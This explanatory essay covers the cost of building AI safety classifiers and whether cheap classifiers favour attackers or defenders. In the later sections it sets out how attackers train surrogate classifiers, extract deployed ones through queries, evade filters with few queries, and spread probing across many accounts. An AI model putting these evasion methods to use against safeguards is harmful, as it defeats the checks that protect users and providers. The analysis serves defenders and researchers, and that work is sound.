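# What the near-zero cost of building safety classifiers means for attackers and defenders

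## Safety classifiers and the two arguments about cheap ones

A safety classifier is a model that labels the text going into or coming out of an AI system as allowed or blocked. Companies that run chatbots use one alongside the main language model because users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to answer harmful requests it was trained to refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic ran thousands of automated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model alone blocked 14% of them, and adding classifiers raised that to 95%.

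In the conference talk *AI Guardrails*, Carpentero (2026) showed how to train a basic safety classifier for under a dollar. The low price helps both attackers and defenders. An attacker can build a copy of a company's classifier and practice on it, while the company can build dozens of different ones and replace them often. Which side gains more depends on how these models work and on whether several easily confused factual claims are true.

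### Where the classifier sits

A classifier can read the user's prompt, the main model's answer, or the whole exchange. Sharma and colleagues used two classifiers, one that reads the prompt and one that scores the answer again after every token (a word or piece of a word). The system cuts the answer off if the score goes too high. Scoring the answer as the model writes it lets the user still read the text as it appears.

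When one classifier reads only the prompt and another reads only the answer, some attacks can get past both. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers were obtaining answers that looked harmless to a classifier that had not read the question. They replaced the pair with a classifier that scores the answer together with the prompt. Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the new design, which is about half the rate, though 2 cases are too few to estimate a rate reliably. The new design also cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, the team used a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one. In their final version, about 5.5% of traffic reaches the second stage.

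The cheap first stage in that version is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations instead of its text. Activations are the long lists of numbers a language model computes for each token on the way to its output. In the simplest design that *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes, the probe's score for a text of n tokens is

score = (1/n) × (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ)

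where xⱼ is the list of activations for token j and w is a list of weights learned in training. The main model has computed the x's already, so the probe adds only the multiplication. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on a model of 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), against 8 billion operations for a separate classifier of 4 billion parameters.

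Systems that fetch web pages or operate software need checks in more places. Carpentero recommends also classifying retrieved documents, tool descriptions and an agent's plans, since a harmless request can bring in a harmful document.

### How one is made

A safety classifier starts as a pretrained model, which has already learned the general patterns of language from a large body of text. A language model fine-tuned into a safety classifier is usually called a guard model. Meta's Llama Guard is based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and WildGuard on a Mistral model of the same size, according to the survey of earlier guards in *ExpGuard* (2026). Much smaller pretrained models also work. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) built a 0.3-billion-parameter classifier whose average score on prompt benchmarks came within 1.7 points of the best of six guards with 7 to 27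 billion parameters.

The next step is to collect labeled examples, which are texts marked safe or unsafe. People can label the texts, or a language model can write examples on request. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a model generate prompts and answers of each kind. When a new threat appears, developers can change the list and have the model generate new training data.

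Fine-tuning then continues the pretrained model's training on those examples, adjusting its parameters until its output matches the labels. Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition beside them. LoRA replaces a d × k matrix W in the model with W + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is small. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and r = 16, LoRA trains 32,768 numbers instead of 1,048,576.

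Adjusting fewer parameters need not reduce accuracy much. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained prompt classifiers on 29,095 labeled prompts using LoRA, which adjusted about 8 million parameters, and full fine-tuning, which adjusted 396 million. Full fine-tuning initially led by about two points. After the team used the same search to choose the learning rate (how much each training step changes the parameters) for both methods, both scored about 84% on the model type they tested.

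### The threshold

Most classifiers output a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the system blocks a request. Suppose a classifier scores five harmful requests at 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.30, and five harmless ones at 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The harmless request at 0.60 might be "how to kill a mosquito", which *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives as an example of an innocent question with alarming words.

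| Block at or above | Harmful requests missed (of 5) | Harmless requests refused (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also refuses more innocent people. No threshold classifies all ten requests correctly, because the harmless mosquito question scored higher than two of the harmful requests. Only a classifier that ranks the requests better would fix this.

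In practice, false refusals, in which a harmless request goes unanswered, do most to limit how strict a defender can be, since nearly all traffic is harmless. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most attacks while false refusals stayed under fixed limits, such as half a percentage point of extra refusals on one collection of ordinary multi-turn conversations. Their prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attack without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain. But it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, which is more than any company could accept. A later system, with new training data as well as new thresholds, added 0.38 percentage points of refusals, and the one Cunningham and colleagues finished a year later flagged 0.05% of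 traffic. A claim that a classifier stops a given share of attacks therefore means little without its false refusal rate.

### What the attacker can reach

How hard a classifier is to evade depends on what the attacker can see of it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning partly by this, and three situations matter here.

With full access, the attacker has the model itself and can calculate how any change to an input would affect the score. Anyone who downloads an open guard model has full access to it. NIST's "white-box" setting is a strict version of full access that also includes the training data.

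An attacker with access only to decisions submits inputs and learns whether each one passed. NIST treats this as more restrictive than a setting where the system also returns its scores. A chatbot user may learn even less, because a refusal can come from the classifier or the main model, and the user often can't tell which.

The remaining attacker can test attacks only on a surrogate, the attacker's own classifier that stands in for the deployed one. Some surrogates are trained on the deployed classifier's observed decisions, a method called extraction, which first requires a period of access to those decisions. Others are trained on public data alone, without querying the target. NIST records a case in which researchers trained a "shadow" model and used what they learned from it to get past Proofpoint's email filter. It lists the case as a demonstration, with no resulting attack in the wild.

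An adaptive attacker knows the defense or observes its decisions, and adjusts to it. All three kinds of access allow some adaptation, but they give the attacker very different amounts of information.

### The two arguments

Who gains depends on the offense-defense balance, a term that Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, trace to military studies and define as the comparative investment each side needs to win. For safety classifiers, this means how much an attacker must spend to succeed relative to what the defender spends to prevent it. If costs fall for both sides, the balance could move either way. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modeled ground invasions and attacks on software flaws. In both cases, they found that growing investment favors the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high. Murphy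 and Stone explain why this happens in software. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, so a poorly funded defender usually loses. But a fixed program has a finite number of flaws, so a well-funded defender could in principle find them all. A classifier must handle anything a person can type, so the ways past it may not be finite in a way that helps the defender.

The case that cheap classifiers favor attackers has four premises.

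A1. *A surrogate is cheap to build.* The attacker needs the same ingredients as the defender, and many are public. Carpentero's roughly 75,000 training examples came from 20 open sources.

A2. *The surrogate resembles the deployed classifier.* Fidelity measures how often the two give the same decision, and it depends heavily on which inputs are tested. Two competent classifiers will agree that a soup recipe is harmless, but that is weak evidence that they agree on the odd, borderline inputs an attacker cares about.

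A3. *What evades the surrogate evades the original.* The transfer rate measures how often this is true. If 100 inputs get past the surrogate and 30 of those also get past the deployed classifier, the transfer rate is 30%. For the attack to succeed, the main model must then give a useful answer, so researchers also report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer from the protected system.

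A4. *The provider cannot see practice on the surrogate.* The surrogate runs on the attacker's own machine, so the provider's staff cannot review the attempts and close the account, as they can with attempts on the live service.

The case for defenders starts from the same fact about price.

D1. *Many classifiers are cheap to build.* LoRA also reduces the storage they need. Hu and colleagues calculate that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 take up about 354 gigabytes, while 100 full copies would need 35 terabytes.

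D2. *They fail on different inputs.* If so, the defender can combine several classifiers into an ensemble, which turns their verdicts into one decision. Suppose three classifiers each miss 10% of attacks, and the system blocks an input if any of them flags it. If their misses are independent, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three, but if they all miss the same attacks, 10% still get through. The three classifiers' false refusals can also add up.

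D3. *Replacing classifiers makes the attacker's knowledge out of date.* A defender can switch to a different classifier periodically (rotation) or pick one at random for each request (randomization). What an attacker has learned from earlier requests may then not apply to the classifier that checks the next one.

D4. *Defenders can quickly patch a classifier against a new attack.* They add examples of the attack to the training data, fine-tune again and deploy the result. One reason Carpentero gives for preferring a small model is that it can be retrained cheaply as attacks change.

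In the attacker's argument, the surrogate is a useful guide to the real classifier only if A1, A2 and A3 all hold, though A2 may need to hold only for the inputs the attacker tries. A4 then explains why practicing on the surrogate is better than practicing on the live service. The defender's argument depends on D1 throughout, but D2, D3 and D4 are separate ways of using many classifiers, and one could fail while another holds.

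The two sets of premises also depend on each other. A3 and D2 both largely concern how many mistakes separately trained classifiers share. The more they share, the better an attacker's surrogate predicts the defender's classifier and the less an ensemble helps. A defender can separate these two effects only by varying the classifiers in a way the attacker can't reproduce, such as training on private data or using a probe on a model whose activations outsiders never see. A4 and D4 also conflict, because a patch needs an example of the attack, and if the attacker has practiced in private, the defender's first example may be the attack that worked.

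## What a safety classifier costs to build and what stays expensive

Both arguments assume that a safety classifier costs little (premises A1 and D1). That cost has four parts: computing time to train the classifier, labeled examples for it to learn from, running it on every request, and testing it. Training is now so cheap that its cost hardly matters to either side. The other three costs depend heavily on what the classifier has to do.

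### Training

A common rule of thumb gives the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Carpentero recommends starting with a model of about 150 million parameters. If the 75,000 training examples average 1,000 tokens, they total 75 million tokens, and training takes 6 × 150 million × 75 million, or about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations. A data-center graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip most developers train on, can sustain around 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the run takes about 11 minutes and costs 38 cents at a rent of $2 an hour. The assumed length is probably too high, since half the prompts in some training sets have fewer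 than 20 tokens. A developer may also go through the data more than once, and each extra pass would add 38 cents. Carpentero's figure of under a dollar is plausible either way. A larger version, with roughly 400 million parameters, got the talk's best score of almost 85% accuracy, about six points above the small one. By the same estimate, it would cost about a dollar to train.

Actual costs are in this range. Alderete and colleagues trained and scored 30 classifiers of about 400 million parameters in a total of 7.14 hours of GPU time, or about 19 cents each at the average rate they paid. None of these prices includes pretraining. Their starting model had been pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, and by the same rule, that would cost about $27,000 at $2 an hour. Its makers give the model away, so neither attackers nor defenders have to pay for that step.

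Training can be cheaper still if the pretrained model stays fixed. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier built for the Singapore government, where users mix English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. An existing OpenAI model turns each text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, and the team trained only a small network of 0.85 million parameters to classify the embeddings. In a pilot, training took 60 seconds on an ordinary CPU, presumably not counting the time to compute the embeddings. Fine-tuning Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, took 16 hours on a GPU, or about $32 at the same rental rate. The small network did slightly better on the team's own test and four points worse on a public benchmark of Singaporean English.

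### How well small classifiers score

Most of these studies report an F1 score, which combines recall (the share of harmful inputs the classifier catches) with precision (the share of flagged inputs that really are harmful):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier that flags almost nothing has low recall, so its F1 is low too. But a classifier that flags everything can get a high F1 if nearly all the test inputs are harmful, which matters for one of the results below.

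*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest design, which uses no neural network. It runs LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, on little more than the frequencies of words and short character strings in each prompt. The table compares this design with three small neural classifiers. Balanced accuracy, in the last row, is the average of the share of harmful prompts caught and the share of harmless prompts let through, so guessing scores 50%.

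| Study | Small classifier | Training data | Small classifier's score | Larger model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majhi and colleagues | LightGBM, on a CPU | 27,641 prompts from public collections | F1 of 96.8% | 97.4% (Gemma, 2 billion parameters) |
| Tan and colleagues, pilot | 0.85 million parameters plus OpenAI embeddings | about 31,000 sentences | F1 of 82.9% | 82.1% (Llama Guard 3, 8 billion) |
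| Zaratiana and colleagues, on answers | 0.3 billion parameters | a public collection, partly relabeled by GPT-4.1 | F1 of 82.7% | 84.1% (Qwen3Guard, 8 billion) |
| Alderete and colleagues | 0.4 billion parameters | 29,095 prompts | balanced accuracy of 84.6% | 76.8% to 78.9% (Ministral, 8 billion, with instructions but no training) |

In every row, the small classifier scores within two points of the larger model or beats it. But three of the four tests drew on the same sources as the training data, which makes them the easiest kind of test. Scores fell sharply when researchers changed the source.

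### Running the classifier

Majhi and colleagues estimated what their classifiers would cost to run on rented cloud servers that handle one request at a time. Per million requests, a linear classifier using word frequencies would cost less than 20 cents, LightGBM $2.77, and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma $13.54. DeBERTa-v3, a neural model about the size of Carpentero's smaller one, would cost $7.68. At that price, running the model costs more than the 38 cents for training after about 50,000 requests. A large provider receives that many almost immediately, while an attacker who tries 10,000 inputs on a surrogate spends about 8 cents.

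Busy services can lower the cost per request by processing requests in batches. The classifier that Zaratiana and colleagues built handled 34 texts a second one at a time and 253 a second in batches of 16. It took 26 milliseconds to classify a short text, compared with 426 milliseconds for a guard model with 8 billion parameters. The larger model generates its verdict one token at a time, while the smaller one scores all the possible labels in a single pass.

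A company that owns the main model can screen requests even more cheaply with a probe, which reuses what that model has already computed. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, reports that screening requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the computing cost. A probe avoids nearly all of that added cost.

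The team puts a probe's compute at about 0.1% of the main model's, an illustrative figure because the real one depends on confidential details. They also copied the model's final layer and retrained the copy to judge whether a prompt is harmful. The copy shares all the earlier layers with the main model, so it needs extra compute only for one layer and a short question added to the prompt, or about 4.25%. It detected harmful prompts about as well as a separate classifier using 25% of the main model's compute. The better probes performed between separate classifiers using 2% and 9%.

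How a probe combines its scores for individual tokens matters a good deal. Simply averaging over the prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier, because a few harmful tokens hardly change the average of a long prompt. The team got better results from a moving average, which gives recent tokens more weight:

mₜ = 0.5 × sₜ + 0.5 × mₜ₋₁

Here sₜ is the score of token t, and the probe's final score is the highest value that m reaches. Suppose 20 consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 1 and the rest score 0. The plain average is 0.02, but the moving average rises to 0.97 after the first five harmful tokens, so the probe flags the prompt however long the harmless part is.

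These savings go mainly to defenders, since an attacker can't read the activations of a model that runs on someone else's servers. The study also doesn't show how well a probe works against an attacker who adapts to it, because the human attacks in its test data came from people trying to beat other classifiers.

### Labels for unusual and expert harms

Labels for common harms cost almost nothing. Public collections contain tens of thousands of them, and language models can add more. Tan and colleagues compared labels from six language models with labels from six people, then had the three models that agreed best with the people label the whole data set.

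But labeled text helps only if it resembles the text the classifier will be used on. When the same team trained its classifier on public English data alone, the average F1 was 45.3%. Training on Singaporean forum comments alone gave 80.3%, and training on both gave 81.5%. Adding Malay and Tamil translations of the comments, produced by a language model, made the results worse, perhaps because the translations lost some of the abuse. To cover a less common language, a developer still has to find people who write in it.

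New kinds of attack cause the same problem. Majhi and colleagues also trained classifiers on four collections of jailbreaks and tested them on five others. LightGBM, which had nearly matched Gemma on familiar sources, caught 26% of the harmful prompts, while Gemma caught 66.5%. F1 is misleading here because 97% of the test prompts were harmful, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 98.5%. Another neural model, Mamba-130M, caught 97.5% of the harmful prompts, though its training data may have included some of the same sources. As the first stage of a cascade, LightGBM passed 72% of the harmful prompts as safe with enough confidence that they never reached the stronger second stage.

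Even human labels are less reliable than they look. In the data set that Alderete and colleagues used, annotators agreed with each other 74% of the time. The team also found that 219 of the 1,964 test examples repeated a prompt from the training data, 34 of them with the opposite label. More computing time can't fix these errors, and finding them took a careful audit.

Expert subjects are even harder, because most annotators can't tell a dangerous request from a routine one. In 2026, the biology software company LatchBio tested six open classifiers on 33 tasks that posed a biological threat and 40 from ordinary research (*Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*). Llama Guard 4 caught the most threats, flagging 76% of them, but it also refused 55% of the legitimate work. With so few tasks, even that gap could be partly luck. The reasons it gave were less accurate than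 the totals, since it applied its category for biological and similar weapons 34 times to legitimate research and only 3 times to real threats. The classifiers seemed to react to the names of diseases, and most of them refused a project to control malaria.

LatchBio's method put the classifiers at a disadvantage in some ways. It pasted long files of genetic data into the prompts, and one guard model produced repetitive nonsense. Four of the six classifiers had only their own general categories to apply. The other two received a written biosecurity policy but still did poorly. One caught 24% of the threats, and the other gave legitimate tasks higher danger scores than threats on average. The test is therefore weak evidence about how a classifier trained for biology would perform, but it does show that a free, general-purpose one is a poor substitute.

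Training a specialized classifier takes people who know the subject, whether they label examples themselves or check what a language model writes. If a biologist earns $100 an hour and needs five minutes per example, labeling 10,000 examples would cost about $83,000, compared with 38 cents for the training run.

### Low false refusals

Small classifiers are also prone to flagging harmless requests that look harmful. Alderete and colleagues tested theirs on 15,000 such prompts, and the classifiers flagged between 27% and 66% of them, depending on the version. The 8-billion-parameter model, which the team had not trained for safety, flagged 2% to 3%.

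The team tested whether a different threshold would be enough by adjusting four small classifiers so that each caught as many harmful prompts as the large model did. The small classifiers still flagged 11 to 33 times as many harmless prompts as the large model. A change in training helped more. When the team trained one small model to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict, its rate of false flags fell from 66% to 29%. This improvement was cheap because the large model had written all the example reasons automatically, but 29% is still more than ten times the large model's rate.

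Zaratiana and colleagues found a similar weakness in their classifier. It had an F1 of 74.3% on XSTest, a benchmark that tests for unnecessary refusals, compared with 94.7% for the 7-billion-parameter WildGuard. They say their classifier's sensitivity to harmless trigger words still needs to be fixed.

Real traffic contains fewer of these tricky prompts, so the rates in use would be lower, but the target is also much lower. Anthropic's 2026 system flags 0.05% of traffic. If the errors behind Carpentero's 85% accuracy were spread evenly, the classifier would refuse 15% of harmless test prompts, 300 times that rate. Nobody can tell from a benchmark score how much of that gap would disappear on ordinary requests. Carpentero describes the classifier as a baseline for others to improve on, not the gold standard for safety.

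To estimate a false refusal rate of 0.05% to within about a fifth of its value, a tester needs around 100 false refusals, which means running about 200,000 harmless requests. Someone then has to read the flagged requests to confirm they were harmless. A large provider gets that much traffic within hours, but a small company or an outside researcher may never have it.

### Robustness and testing

All the scores so far come from fixed sets of prompts, but an attacker can keep changing the input. *On Guardrail Models Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 15 guard models and found that a single adversarial token made them misclassify the input 44.5% of the time on average.

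 The same study found that simple changes to the input were enough to evade most of them.

The small classifiers that Alderete and colleagues trained were fragile too. A trivial formatting change lowered their accuracy by between 8 and 23 points. On a collection that includes prompts disguised to get past safeguards, they scored between 54.5% and 69.6%, while the large model scored between 73% and 78%. Guessing scores 50%.

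Testing costs more than training even when no human attacker takes part. The study by Alderete and colleagues, including pilots, repeated runs and follow-ups, cost $88.60 in computing time, more than 400 times the price of a single classifier. Human attackers are far more expensive. People spent more than 3,000 hours attacking Anthropic's first prototype. Even at $20 an hour, that would cost $60,000, or about 160,000 times as much as the 38-cent training run. Automated attacks cost less, and a developer can repeat them on each new version.

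### What "near-zero" applies to

Training a safety classifier costs almost nothing. The cost is also near zero for a classifier that catches common harms in prompts much like its training data, because other people have already paid for the pretrained model and the labels. It is no longer near zero if the classifier has to recognize expert harms, refuse almost no legitimate requests, or be thoroughly tested against attack.

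The difference favors attackers at this stage. A surrogate can be useful even if it refuses harmless requests and breaks under attack, because it only has to resemble the deployed classifier on the inputs the attacker tries. A1 therefore holds almost entirely, although private or expert training data may make a close copy harder to build. D1 holds for building classifiers but much less for deploying them. A defender who trains 50 versions for $20 can run the same labeled test set on all of them, but has to pay human testers again for each version they attack.

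## How closely an attacker can copy a deployed classifier

An attacker can train a surrogate for less than a dollar, but practicing on it is only worthwhile if it behaves like the company's classifier (premise A2). How closely the two match depends mainly on whether the attacker downloads the surrogate, trains it on public data or extracts it from the deployed classifier's decisions.

### Where a surrogate comes from

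If a company deploys Llama Guard unchanged, an attacker can download the same model and get the same score as the company on every input, without any contact with the company. The attacker may still not know which guard model the company chose or where it set the threshold. If the company fine-tuned the model on private data, the public version only approximates it.

When the classifier is private, an attacker can train a surrogate on public examples or on examples that a language model writes from the company's published usage policy. This doesn't require contact with the company either, so the company has nothing to detect. The two classifiers will agree only where both learned the right answer or picked up the same mistake from similar data. They may agree often on common harms, but can agree very little on expert subjects. In LatchBio's biosecurity test, one guard model flagged 76% of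 the threats and another flagged 24%, so they disagreed on at least 52% of them.

Extraction is the only route that requires contact with the deployed classifier. MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogs attacks on AI systems, lists much the same three routes in an entry reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Create Proxy AI Model*. An attacker can also combine routes, for example by starting from an open guard model and correcting it with the deployed classifier's observed decisions.

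Extraction also lets an attacker avoid paying for expert labels, because querying the finished classifier gives them the benefit of the experts' work. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that the number of queries needed to copy a simple model doesn't depend on how much data the owner used to train it.

### Fidelity, accuracy and usefulness

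A surrogate's fidelity can be very different from its accuracy, which compares its decisions with the correct labels. Suppose a deployed classifier gets 85 of 100 prompts right. One surrogate gets 90 right, but its ten mistakes are all on prompts the deployed classifier gets right. The two disagree on 25 prompts, so its fidelity is 75%. Another surrogate makes the same 15 mistakes as the deployed classifier and three more. It is only 82% accurate, but its fidelity is 97%. The less accurate surrogate is far more useful to an attacker, who is looking for the deployed classifier's mistakes.

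A copy can have very high fidelity on ordinary traffic and still be useless to an attacker. For example, a program that allowed everything would agree with Anthropic's 2026 system 99.95% of the time. When Tramèr and colleagues copied models with several classes using labels alone, the copies agreed with the originals more often on ordinary test data than on inputs drawn at random from the whole range of possible values. They suggest that ordinary inputs tend to lie far from the decision boundary, where a model switches from one label to another. An attacker trying to evade a classifier works close to that boundary, so fidelity measured on ordinary prompts probably overstates how good the copy is there.

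A copy can be useful to an attacker without being very faithful. Tramèr and colleagues describe work by Papernot and others, who aimed for only about 80% agreement with the neural networks they copied. For comparison, two classifiers that are each 85% accurate and make independent mistakes agree 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Inputs that fooled Papernot's copies still fooled the originals with high probability. A fidelity score can't replace a direct measurement of how often evasions carry over.

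### Evading a classifier without copying it

An attacker may not need a good copy at all. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied an attacker who can submit any message to a filter and see whether it passes. The attacker has an ideal message x*, such as the most persuasive version of a spam email, and wants to change it as little as possible. The cost of an altered message x is

a(x) = c₁|x₁ − x₁*| + c₂|x₂ − x₂*| + … + cₙ|xₙ − xₙ*|

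Here each xᵢ is a feature, such as whether a certain word appears, and cᵢ is how much changing that feature hurts the message. In the simplest case every c is 1, so the cost is the number of words changed. The attacker succeeds by finding a message that passes the classifier and has a cost within a fixed multiple of the lowest possible for a passing message. The number of queries must grow no faster than polynomially with the number of features n, for example as n² or n³ but not 2ⁿ.

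Lowd and Meek studied linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each word and block the message if the total is above a threshold. They proved that finding out whether a given word ever affects the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does it in polynomial time for every filter. A word with a tiny weight matters only if some combination of other words brings the total almost exactly to the threshold, and checking for such a combination is as hard as deciding whether some numbers on a list add up to a given sum. But when all changes count equally, an attacker can always find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using polynomially many queries, without having to identify the words that matter only in rare combinations.

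They also tested this on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, each with almost 290,000 features. Their simulated attacker used lists of 1,000 to 23,000 English words. In more than half of the completed runs, disguising the message took at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and it never took more than 50% more. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and word list, so even the highest median was below the number of features. These figures exclude runs that failed at the start, which were 16% for one filter and 28% for the other.

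*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, 2010) extended the result to any classifier whose allowed or blocked inputs form a convex region, one without dents or holes. An attacker can evade such a classifier without reconstructing its boundary, which is hard in general. A longer version, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), shows that searching directly for an input that gets through also takes fewer queries on linear classifiers than Lowd and Meek's approach of copying the filter first.

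None of these theorems covers a fine-tuned language model, whose boundary is neither linear nor convex. It is also harder to define how much a change reduces a message's usefulness to the attacker when the target is a chatbot. A spam email with three altered words is still an advertisement, but an altered technical question may no longer get a useful answer. Some classifiers are hard to evade even in theory. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter that allows only two messages. An attacker who knows one may need exponentially many guesses to find the other. A safety classifier can't be that strict, because it has to let nearly all traffic through.

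The theory does show that a filter can be vulnerable even when attackers can't copy it closely. It also somewhat weakens the case for surrogates, since all of these attackers query the live filter directly. A surrogate helps mainly if it reduces the number of those queries or hides the attempts.

### How many queries a copy takes

The number of queries needed to copy a model depends on how many parameters it has and how much each answer reveals. A two-class linear model that returns a probability computes

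score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

A linear classifier with d features has d weights in w plus the constant b, so it has d + 1 unknown numbers. Each returned score gives one equation, so d + 1 suitable queries determine the model exactly. A label reveals much less, because it only shows which side of the boundary the input is on. Tramèr and colleagues measured this difference on several types of model.

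| Model copied | Average queries when the service returns scores | Average queries when it returns only labels |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, two classes | 41 (exact copy) | 827 (over 99% agreement) |
| Linear, several classes | 260 (exact copy) | 26,000 (over 99.9% agreement) |
| Small neural network | 5,410 (over 99.9% agreement) | 108,200 (about 99% agreement) |

Without scores, the attacker needed 20 to 100 times as many queries. The team's largest attack on Amazon's prediction service, against a model they had trained themselves, took 1,485 queries and cost 15 cents.

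Copying the small neural networks from labels alone took about 100 queries per parameter. At that rate, copying a classifier with 150 million parameters would take 15 billion queries, which any company would notice. But this is almost certainly a large overestimate, since an attacker can start from a pretrained model and needs to learn only what the company's fine-tuning added. Alderete and colleagues fine-tuned a larger classifier with only 29,095 labeled prompts. Tramèr and colleagues made a close copy of a face-recognition model with about a tenth as many queries as it had parameters, though that model returned scores rather than labels alone.

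*A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) reports that researchers have shown in theory that if a defender can learn a classifier efficiently, an attacker can also reverse engineer it efficiently. "Efficiently" is too loose to imply a specific number of queries. A reasonable guess for a safety classifier is tens of thousands, about the size of an ordinary training set, but this is an extrapolation from how such classifiers are trained, not a measurement.

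### Two attempts on real systems

In 2019, researchers at the security company Silent Break Security copied part of Proofpoint's email filter, a demonstration that NIST lists. According to the MITRE ATLAS data file, the filter left its scores in the headers of emails it had processed. The researchers collected those scores, trained an offline copy on them, and used what they learned to write malicious emails that the real filter scored favorably.

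The practical damage seems to have been limited. The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, rates the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) argued that the copied score was an intermediate one that the product didn't use directly to block spam. It also said that the company updated its spam rules every five minutes and that most customers ran a newer detection engine as well. Proofpoint had an interest in playing the problem down, but it confirmed that all versions of the product were affected. The case is good evidence that extraction can help someone evade a commercial filter that reveals its scores, but weaker evidence about chatbots, which normally reveal only a refusal.

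The closest test on chatbots is *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025), which reported surrogates of the guardrails of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 with a "rule matching rate" above 0.92, for less than $85 in API fees. That rate came from a multiple-choice test of values covering nine areas of ethics and philosophy. It doesn't measure fidelity, because two systems can give the same answers about ethics and still block different prompts.

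The results on harmful prompts were less impressive. The surrogates separated malicious prompts from harmless ones with 84% to 90% accuracy, but this appears to be measured against the correct labels, not the chatbots' decisions. The team also had other models rate how harmful the answers were. On one set of jailbreak prompts, Llama Guard gave ChatGPT's answers an average harmfulness score of 0.025 and the surrogate's 0.201, about eight times as high. On a different set, GPT-4o rated the surrogate's answers as slightly less harmful than ChatGPT's. Even equal averages wouldn't show that both systems refuse the same requests.

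Yao and colleagues also report "transferability", by which they mean that a surrogate trained on one set of prompts still worked on another. They didn't test whether prompts that got past the surrogate also got past the chatbot. Because a chatbot can refuse without a classifier, the surrogates imitate the behavior of the whole system. The study shows that an attacker can learn something about a commercial chatbot's safety behavior for under $85, but not how closely anyone can copy the chatbot's classifier.

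### Defenses and what they cost honest users

The simplest defense is to return a verdict without a score, and a weaker one is to round the scores. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference, while rounding to two or three made copying harder but still much easier than with labels alone. Hiding scores doesn't affect a chatbot's users, who never see them, but it does limit a business that buys a moderation service and wants to set its own threshold or send borderline cases to a person. Proofpoint told customers they could remove the scores from their emails without losing any core function, although they would lose some ability to see the results in other software.

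Companies can also monitor queries for users who seem to be probing the classifier. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, are skeptical because monitoring tends to rely on an attacker's queries looking unusual, so it fails when they resemble ordinary data, and because an attacker can spread queries over many fake accounts. They cite a campaign that Anthropic disclosed, in which about 24,000 fraudulent accounts held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, or fewer than 700 each on average. The attackers were trying to copy Claude's abilities rather than its safety classifier, but the same tactic would work for both.

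Ordinary-looking queries teach much less about a safety classifier, however. If a classifier blocks a share p of requests, the average information in one verdict, measured in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a blocking rate of 0.05%, seeing whether an ordinary request is blocked gives an attacker about 0.006 bits of information, because the attacker can already guess that it will pass. A request with an even chance of being blocked gives one bit, about 160 times as much. An attacker who wants to learn quickly therefore has to send many borderline requests, which makes the account easier to spot. Some honest users, including biologists, security researchers and novelists, also send borderline requests. If a company blocks suspicious accounts or gives them vaguer answers, as Yao and colleagues suggest, these users are the most likely to be harmed.

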